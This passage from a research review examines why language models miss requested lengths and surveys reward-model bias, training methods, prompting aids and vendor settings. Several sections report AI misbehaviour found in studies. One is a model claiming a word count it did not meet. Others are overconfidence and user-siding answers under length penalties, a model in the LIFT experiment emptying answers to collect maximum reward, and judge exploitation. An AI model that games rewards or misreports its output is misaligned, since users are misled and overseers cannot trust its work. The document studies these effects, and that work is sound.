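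The evidence on cheerful openings is weaker. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, list exclamation marks, "as in 'Sure!'", among the features that reward models can favour. They divided a standard test set according to whether the better or the worse answer had more exclamation marks. The reward model FsfairX chose the better answer 91 percent of the time when that answer had more exclamation marks and 71 percent when it had fewer. For a second model, GRM, the figures were 94 and 86 percent. GRM's accuracy hardly depended on which answer was longer, so a reward model can apparently favour exclamation marks without favouring long answers.

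However, the two groups of pairs may differ in difficulty or subject, and Shinoda and colleagues didn't test answers that differed only in their exclamation marks. When they suppressed the parts of each model most closely linked to their list of biases, accuracy on the pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks rose by one point for FsfairX and not at all for GRM.

They also give an example in which FsfairX scored a false explanation of autumn leaves above a true one. The false answer begins "Sure! Here is a detailed explanation about why leaves change color!" It scored only 0.016 higher, which is nearly a tie, and it was also longer and used bold text, so the opening may not have raised its score.

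*Preference learning in shades of gray* finds that, in at least one dataset, politeness has only a limited influence on which answers people prefer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless groups "politeness inflation" with verbosity and sycophancy, as surface features that training can amplify because they remain when a reward model reduces many human values to one score. The formula for ideal training makes such amplification plausible even when a reward model's preference for politeness is small, but it doesn't show that any particular reward model has that preference.

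None of these studies tested promises about length, so applying their results to "Here is a 100-word summary" is an inference. That sentence sounds more confident than "this may run a little over", and it agrees with the user's request. If the reward model favours both qualities and doesn't check the length, the promise raises the response's score whether or not the summary is 100 words long. Training would then encourage the model to promise the requested length but do little to make it write to that length.

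Doubt about a fact differs from doubt about a word count, and a reward model might score "roughly 100 words" as helpfully precise. Supervised fine-tuning alone could also explain promises to meet a word count, if the example answers often begin with them.

A simple audit would help show whether reward models favour false claims about length. A researcher could take a 140-word summary, written for a request of 100 words, and have a reward model score three versions: one that opens with "Here is a 100-word summary", one that opens with "Here is a summary of about 140 words", and one with no opening line. If the version with the false opening scored highest, training would directly favour false promises. If all three scored about the same, the habit would probably have another cause.

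### Penalising length can make a model overconfident

If training makes answers too long, one remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They compared no penalty with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, and ran each version four times.

With the largest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without one. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

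A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words, and the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, so dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the language model to exploit a related one. They demonstrated it with one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

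A penalty on length might also encourage models to agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

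The length penalty takes off the same number of points for each additional word whether the user asked for 50 words or 2,000, so it could reduce overshoot on short requests but worsen undershoot on long ones. A reward based on the distance from the requested length, like the one in *LARFT*, avoids this problem.

### Why ordinary audits miss such side effects

An ordinary audit tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training changes which answers the language model writes, so an audit can show that a bias is gone from the scores on that set without showing how the trained model will behave.

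In the invented example, the starting model was 20 times as likely to write the compliant 45-word answer as the 120-word one, but after training it favoured the long one by about 7 to 1. Suppose a different starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write the short answer. With the same reward model and β, training reduces those odds to 1,000 to 148, so the model still favours the short answer by about 7 to 1. An audit of the reward model would give the same result in both cases, because it doesn't involve the starting model.

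Audits that only check which of two answers scores higher also miss the size of the difference. Doubling every score would leave the rankings unchanged, but in the original example it would raise the long answer's lead to 1. That lead would multiply the long answer's odds by e^10 (about 22,000) instead of 148, and the model would then favour it by about 1,100 to 1.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of the first point. They construct four cases in which every measurement an auditor could make on the audit's collection of answers is identical. The correction works as intended in the first case, works but strengthens a different bias in the second, strengthens a different bias without improving the model in the third, and makes the model worse in the fourth. Even an auditor who knew the true quality of every answer in the collection couldn't distinguish the four cases.

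*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to remove length bias from a finished reward model. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models, the average size of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one.

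They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model, or to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias instead of moving it. To test length instructions, such a check would also need prompts that request a range of lengths, since average length alone can't show whether a model follows those instructions better.

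### Does length bias explain the misses?

Length bias fits some benchmark results well, especially recent models' tendency to exceed targets of up to 1,024 tokens. Experiments by Bu and Cai and their colleagues show that reward models can make answers meaningfully longer.

A bias toward long answers in reward models doesn't fit the results for very short targets. Zhao and colleagues found that reward scores rose fastest with length below 100 tokens, so a model trained on such scores should overshoot most when asked for only a few words. But with targets of 5 to 12 words, Zhan and colleagues found that answers were more often too short than too long. The companies behind those models may have used reward models that score length differently, or the instruction may have outweighed the bias.

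A preference for long answers also doesn't explain why models fall far short of targets of several thousand words. A reward model whose score stays flat as length increases would not discourage an 8,000-word answer, though one that penalises verbosity might. But preference training can't be the original cause of the shortfall, because the base models that Zhang and colleagues tested had not been through it and also fell far short.

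The broader version of the explanation, that training favours some typical length, is better because it explains answers that are too short as well as too long, and doesn't require every reward model to score long answers higher. It only requires that the reward model's scores depend on something other than the requested length. Cai and colleagues found this in their tests, and the tests by Wen and colleagues suggest it.

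## Training experiments: teaching models to count and to comply

Training experiments can test a cause more directly than benchmarks or probes, because researchers change one thing about how a model learns and then measure its compliance again. If a few thousand examples are enough to make a model follow length instructions, its architecture did not make failure inevitable, since the retrained model still writes one token at a time, in tokens that don't correspond one-to-one with words.

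Even when training gets a model to follow length instructions, the improvement doesn't show why it failed before. The model may have learned to measure length, or it may have already measured length well enough and only learned to stop in the right place. To tell which, researchers have to train one ability without the other.

### Teaching models to obey a limit

An early success came from changing the comparisons used in preference training. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* started with 3,200 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Prompts in such collections rarely set a length limit, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn that keeping to a limit can matter more than giving a fuller answer.

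The researchers dropped pairs whose lengths differed by less than ten words and turned each remaining pair into two new ones by adding a limit to the prompt. Suppose people preferred a 150-word answer to an 80-word one. Under a limit of 160 words, both answers comply and the longer one still wins. Under the second limit, a random number between the two lengths such as 110, the longer answer is over the limit, so the shorter one wins. If people had preferred the shorter answer, it would win under both limits.

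When the preference reverses, the same two answers appear with opposite preference labels, and only the length limit in the prompt differs. A model has to use the limit to fit both labels, because always favouring the longer, shorter or better answer would fit only one. A reward model that ignored the prompt, as those trained by Cai and colleagues mostly did, would always get one of the two wrong.

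The researchers then ran direct preference optimization on the original pairs plus nearly 6,000 new ones. They tested the retrained models on 802 general requests with length limits. The limit for each request was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models of the time had given without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded these limits 49 percent of the time. The table shows how often the retrained models exceeded them.

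| Starting model | Ordinary preference training | With the length-limited pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% |

When the prompt set no limit, the Llama-2-70B base model averaged 220 words after training on the new pairs and 211 after ordinary training, so the new pairs did not simply make answers shorter. A version trained with a general penalty on length still broke 45 percent of the limits. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original length, the ordinary version broke nearly all of them. The version trained on the new pairs broke fewer than 10 percent, although few of its training examples had limits that low.

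Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote more words on average after the new training than after the ordinary kind (161 compared with 143) but broke fewer limits, so it was probably fitting its answers to the limits more closely rather than just leaving a wide margin. The study used only upper limits and always phrased them the same way. Zhan and colleagues found that rewording an instruction can greatly reduce compliance, so the gains may not fully carry over to the ways users phrase their requests.

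### Long answers need long examples

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, studied the opposite failure, in which models write too little. They asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and found that none wrote more than about 2,000. They suspected that the example answers in supervised fine-tuning were too short. To test this, they trained the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a collection of 180,000 chat examples, removing answers above a different length from each.

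| Longest answer left in the training data | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ in only 2 percent of their examples, yet the longest output doubled. This is good evidence that fine-tuning data can limit how much a model writes, because the base model was the same each time.

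Bai and colleagues then raised the limit. They had GPT-4o plan long texts and write them a paragraph at a time, which produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. After training on these and ordinary data, GLM-4-9B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Its length score on requests for 4,000 words or more rose from 0 to 80 out of 100. A limit remained, perhaps because fewer than 100 of the new examples were longer than 20,000 words. *WritingBench* (2025) found that most models still stopped at around 3,000 tokens, with LongWriter one of two exceptions.

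Bai and colleagues also tried training on 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, with instructions that a model had written afterwards to fit them, but the score on the longest requests stayed at 0. They blame the messy web text and the instructions, which were unlike those real users write. If they are right about the instructions, a model has to learn which requests call for a long answer, not just see long texts.

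LIFEBench traced early stopping to pretraining because base models also stopped early. The two findings are compatible, since a base model may start out writing short answers and fine-tuning on short examples would not change that. Fine-tuning on 6,000 suitable examples did change it, so the habit was not a fixed limit of the model.

LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B did worse on exact lengths in LIFEBench than Meta's own chat model, but the GLM experiment suggests that the long training examples may not be the reason. Adding them to GLM's training data left the LongWriter score on requests below 500 words almost unchanged (83.9, compared with 83.8 without them). The rest of the Llama version's fine-tuning data also differed from that of Meta's model. But the LongWriter score could miss a moderate drift towards longer answers, because it gives 67 points to an answer twice as long as requested, where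 LIFEBench would give it 14.

### LARFT: rewarding length and practising counting

*LARFT* trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to meet exact lengths rather than limits. The 8,732 training prompts, in English and Chinese, each specified a length between 10 and 4,000 words. *LARFT* built them by counting the words in existing DeepSeek-R1 answers and having GPT-4.1 add each count to the original request.

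In the reinforcement learning part, the model writes four answers to each prompt and a program scores them by length:

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

L is the number of words in the answer and c is the number requested. A 140-word answer to a request for 100 words gets a reward of 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, and any answer of 200 words or more gets 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method, compares each reward with the group's average reward. If the four answers have 90, 110, 140 and 200 words, their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, with an average of 0.6. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last one less likely, and has almost no effect on the 140-word answer.

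A weakness of this method is that it still encourages the least bad answer when all four are far too long. LARFT makes better use of such answers by showing the model its own text, asking how many words the text contains, and training it to give the correct number. A 140-word answer to a request for 100 words can therefore still help teach the model to count.

LARFT adds the two kinds of training together:

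total loss = length loss + λ × counting loss

λ = 0.005 × [1 + cos(πt / T)]

A loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce. Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The weight λ on counting starts at 0.01, falls to 0.005 halfway through, and reaches 0 at the end. The model therefore practises counting mainly at the start and finishes by training on compliance alone. Without this schedule, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.4 on LIFEBench instead of 80.6.

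| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original chat model | 46.0 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 42.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on length only | 54.1 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| LARFT | 66.4 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 77.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B's average miss fell from 31 percent to 17 percent with reinforcement learning alone and to 11 percent with LARFT. The scoring makes these results look better than LIFEBench's own. The researchers left out targets above 4,000 words, where models do worst. Almost all their scores also equal the result of applying LIFEBench's overshoot formula to the average miss, so short answers did not receive their usual heavier penalty. Ranking the methods by average miss would give the same order.

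The training modestly lowered scores on four general benchmarks, by an average of 1.45 points, but the effect was uneven. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems dropped from 82.5 to 74.5 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly.

Supervised fine-tuning made every model worse, even though it used the same prompts. The researchers took each requested length from the answer itself, so mislabelled examples can't be the reason. They suggest that the long examples dominated training, and that the models saw only correct answers, never a near miss marked as worse. The second suggestion fits the success of length-limited preference pairs, which contain such contrasts. So a developer could include thousands of accurately labelled examples in fine-tuning and still end up with a model that misses its length targets.

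### Better counting did not bring better compliance

*LARFT* found in a control experiment that training models only to count the words in finished texts made almost no difference to how well they followed length instructions. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 46.0 to 46.8.

The researchers then took the models that had practised counting and rewarded them for writing the right length. These models scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone. Full LARFT, which combines the two kinds of training, scored another 3.0 points higher. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because they add up to 6.9 points, whereas LARFT's average lead over the reward alone is 9.5 points in the main results.

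Teaching a model to count improved its compliance only once training also rewarded the right length, which suggests that poor counting was not the only obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's evenly spaced markers also suggested that a model can track length without acting on it. The reward apparently strengthens the connection between the count and the decision to stop, and a more accurate count makes that connection more useful.

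Training on the reward without any counting practice raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 17 points, most of the 27 it gained with LARFT. However, some of those 17 points may come from the model getting better at measuring length during this training, rather than from a stronger connection.

The control is also limited because reporting the word count of a finished text is a different task from tracking length while writing. The counting practice may have improved only the first ability. In that case, the experiment shows that accurate reports don't produce compliance, but not that the models could already track length well enough as they wrote.

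Counting practice might also help by keeping the model's answers varied, which is unrelated to length. Models trained with the reward alone soon settled on a narrow range of answers and stopped improving, while LARFT's answers stayed more varied. Another side task, such as naming the topic of the text, might have the same effect, so training with one would be a useful control. The 3.9-point gain is harder to explain this way, because the models that showed it had finished practising counting before training with the reward began.

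### Did training improve planning?

The researchers also tested whether linear probes could predict the length of an answer from the internal states of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained with the reward alone, and one trained with LARFT. They gave each version 100 prompts with targets from 128 to 512 words and probed its internal states at the first and last tokens of each answer.

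At the first token, the early layers carried almost no information about the final length, but predictions improved sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, the length could already be predicted at layer 2. LARFT had the strongest correlations overall at both points, and its researchers conclude that the training improved planning and awareness of length.

The result for planning has a simpler explanation. Every prompt stated a target length, and LARFT's answers were closer to their targets than the original model's. A probe that just picked up the requested number from the prompt would therefore predict LARFT's answer lengths better, even if training had not changed how the model plans. A better test would give many prompts the same target and check whether the probe can predict which answers will be too long. The experiment shows that a model's internal states predict its answer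 length better after training, but not that the model plans better.

### Controlling the length of reasoning

A reasoning model's working notes can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and developers pay for every one, so they have a strong incentive to control the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens". The number varied at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was:

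r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − actual tokens|

The reward is 0.7 for a correct answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens, and 0 for a wrong answer of exactly the right length. After 700 steps of training on this reward, the model's average output length on maths problems was within about 3 percent of the target for requests of 512 to 3,600 tokens.

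In that figure, overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't, was 18 percent. Another 500 steps of training cut it to 10 percent but slightly lowered accuracy on the maths when the model had a large token budget. Even so, a small model learned to control the length of texts of several thousand tokens, far longer than the sentences in which Dunefsky and colleagues found a countdown mechanism.

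Reasoning may be easier to fit to a length than a summary is, because a model can always check its work again. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. Length control was also weaker on unfamiliar tasks. The average error was 21 percent on general reasoning questions and 41 percent on general knowledge questions, and errors were largest when the model had a large token budget for questions that needed little thought. A task's usual length still influenced the output, as one would expect if a model balances the requested length against the usual one.

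Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version to stay within a maximum length. It was as accurate as a comparable model trained without length control and often used far fewer tokens than the exact-length version. NAVER, a South Korean technology company, used both rewards. Its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with exact targets followed by about 100 with maximums, and budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. These budgets apply to reasoning that users may never see, so a model trained this way could still write a 140-word summary when asked for 100 words.

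### Side effects of rewards on length

Some penalties on reasoning length don't depend on any instruction. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) describes one that applies as an answer nears the maximum length allowed in training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that under such penalties, accuracy can collapse suddenly as answers get shorter, often early in training. One remedy it describes is to apply the penalty only to problems the model already solves reliably enough. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty on ordinary answers made a model overconfident.

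Answers can also shrink when length isn't part of the reward. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public training set in which a model is rewarded for obeying rules a program can check. By step 180, the model was earning the maximum reward, but its median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it had shrunk to 18. Some answers consisted only of the items that the rules required, and later ones included empty section headings. The program never checked whether the model had done the task, so the model learned to leave most of it out.

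Answers did not collapse in this way when Goldstein and colleagues trained models on their own data, which also rewards the content a user asked for. This held even for a version of the data with prompts in the same style as IFTrain's, though on different topics.

Rewarding a model for judged quality can make its answers longer. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with a language model as the judge. Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 149 tokens, compared with 97 in the reference answers. When the researchers added a reward for staying close to the reference length, the average fell to 97 tokens, but the judged score dropped from 67.0 to 48.6. They regard the extra length as exploiting the judge, though some of it may have made the instructions more complete.

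Both experiments trained Qwen models with GRPO, but one made answers much shorter and the other made them longer. The effect of reinforcement learning on length evidently depends on what the reward measures. This supports the broader version of the training explanation, that training can favour lengths unrelated to the user's request.

LARFT's reward checks length but not content, so a model could in principle get the maximum reward for 100 words of nonsense. This did not happen in practice. A judge's quality score for Qwen2.5-7B's long answers fell from 78.6 to 75.7 with the length reward alone, but rose to 82.1 with LARFT. Training also limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour and filtered out repetitive answers, which probably helped.

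### What trained models say about length

None of these experiments measured whether models promise a length or later claim to have met it. They also used open models that are small by current standards. The best results on exact word counts come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and targets of at most 4,000 words. The largest companies may already train on similar rewards, but outsiders can't tell how much of their models' remaining error such training would remove.

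Length rewards could change what models say, because LARFT's program also counts the words in an opening such as "Sure! Here is a 100-word summary". Those six words lower the reward from 1 to 0.94 when the summary itself is exactly 100 words. If the target and the summary were both 10 words, an opening of that length would lower the reward to 0.4. Training should therefore encourage a model to drop the opening or shorten the summary to make room for it, especially when the target is small.

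*SciIF* (2026) gives an example of the first outcome with a different rule. A model asked to write an advertisement entirely in JSON added an explanation before the JSON, but left the explanation out after reinforcement learning. In another example, training brought a blog post under its 300-word limit. These are selected examples, but they suggest that strict checks can remove the acknowledgement along with the failure.

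If a model keeps its opening after such training, "Here is a 100-word summary" will be true more often, but only because the summary is closer to 100 words. The model might still repeat whatever number the user gave. To train the opening statement, a researcher could use prompts that set no length, have the model announce one before it writes, and reward it for matching its announcement. The model could earn the reward by predicting its usual length or by writing to the number it announced. The researcher could tell which it had learned by changing the announced number partway through and letting the model continue.

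## Prompting and generation experiments: helping models without retraining

Researchers can also test a model's ability to write to length without changing the model. They give it something it normally lacks, such as a running word count, a plan or a second attempt, and see whether it then meets the target. If it does, the unaided model could already write a text of the right length and probably lacked a way to keep track of the length. But such help can also work in other ways, since a count inserted into the text reminds the model of the instruction, and a second attempt is another chance to succeed by luck.

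### A running count

After finding that small models misjudge the length of their own summaries, Xiao and colleagues gave the models a counter. It works like this:

1. The prompt states the target length and explains that a tool will report how much the model has written.
2. The model writes until it reaches the end of a sentence.
3. The software pauses the model, counts the text so far and adds a short note with the total.
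4. The model continues with the note in view, and the process repeats until the model ends its answer.

For example, if a note after the fourth sentence of a 100-word summary shows a count of 82 words so far, the model only has to work out that one more short sentence is enough.

Xiao and colleagues used the same three models and US government reports as in their estimation test. The targets were 100 to 400 tokens, 100 to 400 words, or 5 to 30 sentences. Each cell shows the average miss without the counter, then with it.

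| Model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 58 → 61 | 71 → 32 | 15.9 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 → 23 | 61 → 21 | 3.8 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 109 → 34 | 33 → 16 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6 to 48 percent. The remaining misses of 16 to 32 words are roughly the length of a sentence, about what one would expect when the model receives the word count only at the end of each sentence.

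The exception is Qwen3-4B with token targets. Its average miss grew slightly, even though the share of summaries within ten tokens of the target rose from 12 to 21 percent, so a minority of its summaries must have missed by much more than before. When Xiao and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, the average miss fell to 26 tokens, apparently because the example showed how to use the notes.

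The counter can also make answers worse. On general questions with token targets, the quality score of Qwen3-8B's answers fell from 7.8 to 6.8, and Xiao and colleagues observed that the model sometimes sacrificed content to reach the target length. On the government reports, quality scores fell only slightly. Those scores may be too high, because the judge, another language model, rated each summary separately, without comparing it to a fuller version that could have revealed what was missing.

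Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether the number in the note matters or whether any interruption would help. Inserting false counts would test this. A model that relies on the number should stop early if the note gives 120 words when it has written only 80.

### Counting while drafting

A less resource-intensive approach is to have the model keep count itself. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) prompted models to draft a summary as a numbered list with one word per line, then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. They tested six models on a single document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, with eight target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words and five attempts at each. The table shows the average error in length as a share of the target.

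| Model | Plain request | Numbered draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% |

Four models improved and two got worse. The paper's headline improvement of up to 37.6 percent is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop from 14.1 to 8.8. Only this change looks large compared with the scatter in the results.

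Llama 3.1 70B hardly needed help, missing targets of up to 5,000 words by less than 4 percent on average. This result is hard to reconcile with the low scores for long targets in LIFEBench, and it would be worth checking on more than one document. Dunefsky and colleagues found countdown heads in the same model, though they tested it only on single sentences.

Akinfaderin and colleagues explain their gains by saying that "Modern LLMs can count and follow instructions" and only need a procedure, but they didn't test this explanation. They measured only the final paragraph and didn't check whether the model had numbered its draft correctly or copied it faithfully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces in LIFEBench show that both steps can go wrong. The numbered prompt also states the exact length requirement several times, so emphasis may account for some of the gain. Numbering each word is also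 easier than tracking length silently, because the model only has to add one to the last number it wrote.

Their example of a successful 20-word summary has 19 words by an ordinary count. The scoring software apparently reached 20 by counting "Amazon's" as two words. The summary also has no main verb.

The gains disappeared when the task was to write a story. Five of the six models did better with a plain request than with the longer prompt, which raised one model's average miss from 20 to 84 percent. But the story prompt asked for an outline and a well-proportioned plot and left out the numbering, so this result is stronger evidence against planning as a remedy than against counting.

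### Trying again

The blog post *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries* describes a system that answers patients' questions from their medical records. Each answer had to cite the record, follow a set format and stay under 75 words. On the test questions, 64.3 percent of first answers met all the format and length requirements, and 95 percent of the errors were in the word count. When an answer failed, the software named the broken rule and asked for another attempt, up to five times, and every answer eventually passed.

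This doesn't show that the model used the corrections well. If each attempt had an independent 64.3 percent chance of passing, 99.8 percent of answers would pass within six attempts even if the model ignored the feedback. Real attempts aren't independent, since some questions are harder to answer briefly, but measuring how much the feedback added would require a comparison with retries without feedback.

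The answers averaged about 73 words, almost the same as the clinicians' answers. A model that targets a length so close to the 75-word limit will often exceed it. Targeting 60 words would have avoided many of the failures, even if the model counted no more accurately.

### Style rules that shorten answers

Rules unrelated to length can drastically change how long a response is. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small stylistic rules, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", to 40 requests for things like explanations and advice. In one example, the comma rule cut an answer by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 685 to 297 tokens. They call this effect constraint-induced response collapse.

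This happened in all seven chat models tested. When GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, it rated those written under a rule as 17 to 48 percent less comprehensive, and ten human evaluators found similar losses in the three models they assessed. GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found that the restricted answers kept 49.8 percent of them on average.

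Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then had three models answer freely and rewrite the answer under the rule in a second step. These are the shares of the original length that the models kept, averaged over the bans on commas and "the":

| Procedure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule given with the question | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| Answer freely, then rewrite | 96% | 59% | 91% |

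They conclude that the models can write a full answer under the rule, but plan a short one when the rule comes with the question. This is plausible, though the comparison favours rewriting. The rewriting prompt included a long text to work from and an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt lacked. Qwen's answers also shrank to 40 percent of their length when it rewrote them without commas, so it may partly lack the ability to write a full answer under the rule.

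Their other evidence for planning comes from probes, which predicted answer length quite well from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. But two thirds of the prompts contained a rule, so a probe could predict a shorter answer merely by detecting the rule. Such a probe would also do best on the models that collapse most, which is the pattern they found.

Under the same rules, Llama's chat version lost 26 percent of its comprehensiveness, compared with 8 percent for its base version. Mistral's chat version lost 17 percent and its base version 11 percent. Qwen's chat version lost 48 percent, while its base version gained 7 percent. So something in the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its answers lose more comprehensiveness under these rules. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a narrow set of answer templates, and that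 a model gives a minimal answer when a rule blocks the usual one.

If they are right, a model settles on a kind of answer very early, and a typical length comes with it. A request for 100 words would then compete with the usual length of, say, a news summary. They didn't test length instructions, but their two-step method suggests letting the model write its usual summary first, then asking it to cut that to 100 words.

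### Removing the opening line

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested a rule against conversational openings such as "Certainly!" Under this rule, Qwen-2.5-7B's average answer fell from 448 words to 113, and Llama's answers became 18 percent less comprehensive. They think the opening triggers the full-length answer. If so, an acknowledgement would affect the length of what follows, although nothing suggests that it brings that length closer to the number it mentions.

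A simpler possibility is that models treat a request to skip the pleasantries as a request to be terse. A researcher could rule this out by keeping the prompt the same and supplying the first words of the answer, a technique called prefilling. Editing the number in an acknowledgement would also require prefilling. The technique works with open models, but according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject prefilled answers. Developers used prefilling partly to skip introductions, and Anthropic now recommends the instruction "Respond directly without preamble" instead. A developer who adopts this instruction should check whether it also shortens the rest of the answer.

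### How to word a request

Telling a model to "be brief" shortens its answers. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) added short instructions to factual questions and measured how much the answers shrank on average across mostly small, older models.

| Instruction | Average reduction |
| --- | --- |
| "Answer briefly." | about 38% |
| "Answer within X words." (X taken from similar questions) | about 38% |
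| "Answer within X words." (X predicted for each question) | 53% |
| "Only provide the minimal answer." | about 60% |

The most effective instruction specifies what to include and doesn't mention length. When asked to convert 29 centimetres to metres, Gemma-2-9B normally explained the method step by step. It wrote "0.29 m" when told to answer briefly and "0.29" when told to give the minimal answer.

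In a sample of 500 answers, Poddar and colleagues judged that only about 42 percent of the text was the answer itself. Just 5 percent was conversational filler, so removing phrases like "Sure!" saves little by itself. On one set of search questions, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 142 tokens, while the reference answers averaged 27. A 38 percent cut would still leave the model's answers more than three times as long as the references.

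Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, had a model edit questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" to bring the answer under 50 words. The model could make up to four small edits to each question and didn't know the word limit. Edits made without guidance succeeded about 30 percent of the time. With a list of strategies learned from earlier attempts, the success rate ranged from 49 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5 mini. The strategies included setting an explicit limit, imposing a structure and changing the tone. However, an edit could also make the question narrower and easier, in which case a shorter answer doesn't show better compliance.

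Other words in the prompt can work against a length request. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain concepts in exactly 35 words, then removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" answers. Compliance scores, which had been between 0.08 and 0.29, rose to at least 0.95. Removing those phrases plausibly helps, since few explanations can be both comprehensive and 35 words long, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The paper gives two different lists of models, its baseline scores don't match the scores it reports elsewhere for the same prompts, and language models scored the answers, although a program could have counted the words.

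Changing a single verb in a prompt can affect how closely a model meets a word count. Akinfaderin and colleagues tested two plain prompts that asked models to "summarize" or "transform" a document into an exact number of words. Switching from "summarize" to "transform" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average miss from 14 to 27 percent but lowered Claude 3 Haiku's from 24 to 13 percent. Both changes are larger than any produced by the numbered draft. Zhan and colleagues also found that rewording had large effects on very short answers. Together, these results suggest that no phrasing is best for every model and that developers need to test their own prompts.

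### What developers offer

The leading companies provide settings that influence length, but none of those described here accepts a word count. OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a verbosity setting with three levels, which changes how detailed an answer is without imposing a limit. The default is medium, but OpenAI suggests in its GPT-5.5 guide that low is often a better starting point for concise answers.

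Anthropic's nearest equivalent, described in *Effort*, is a five-level setting that mainly controls how much a model thinks and how many tokens it spends. It barely changes the length of replies from Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and Anthropic tells developers to control length through the prompt instead. The setting might still affect whether a model meets a stated length, since Anthropic recommends high effort on Claude Haiku 5.5 for strict instruction following.

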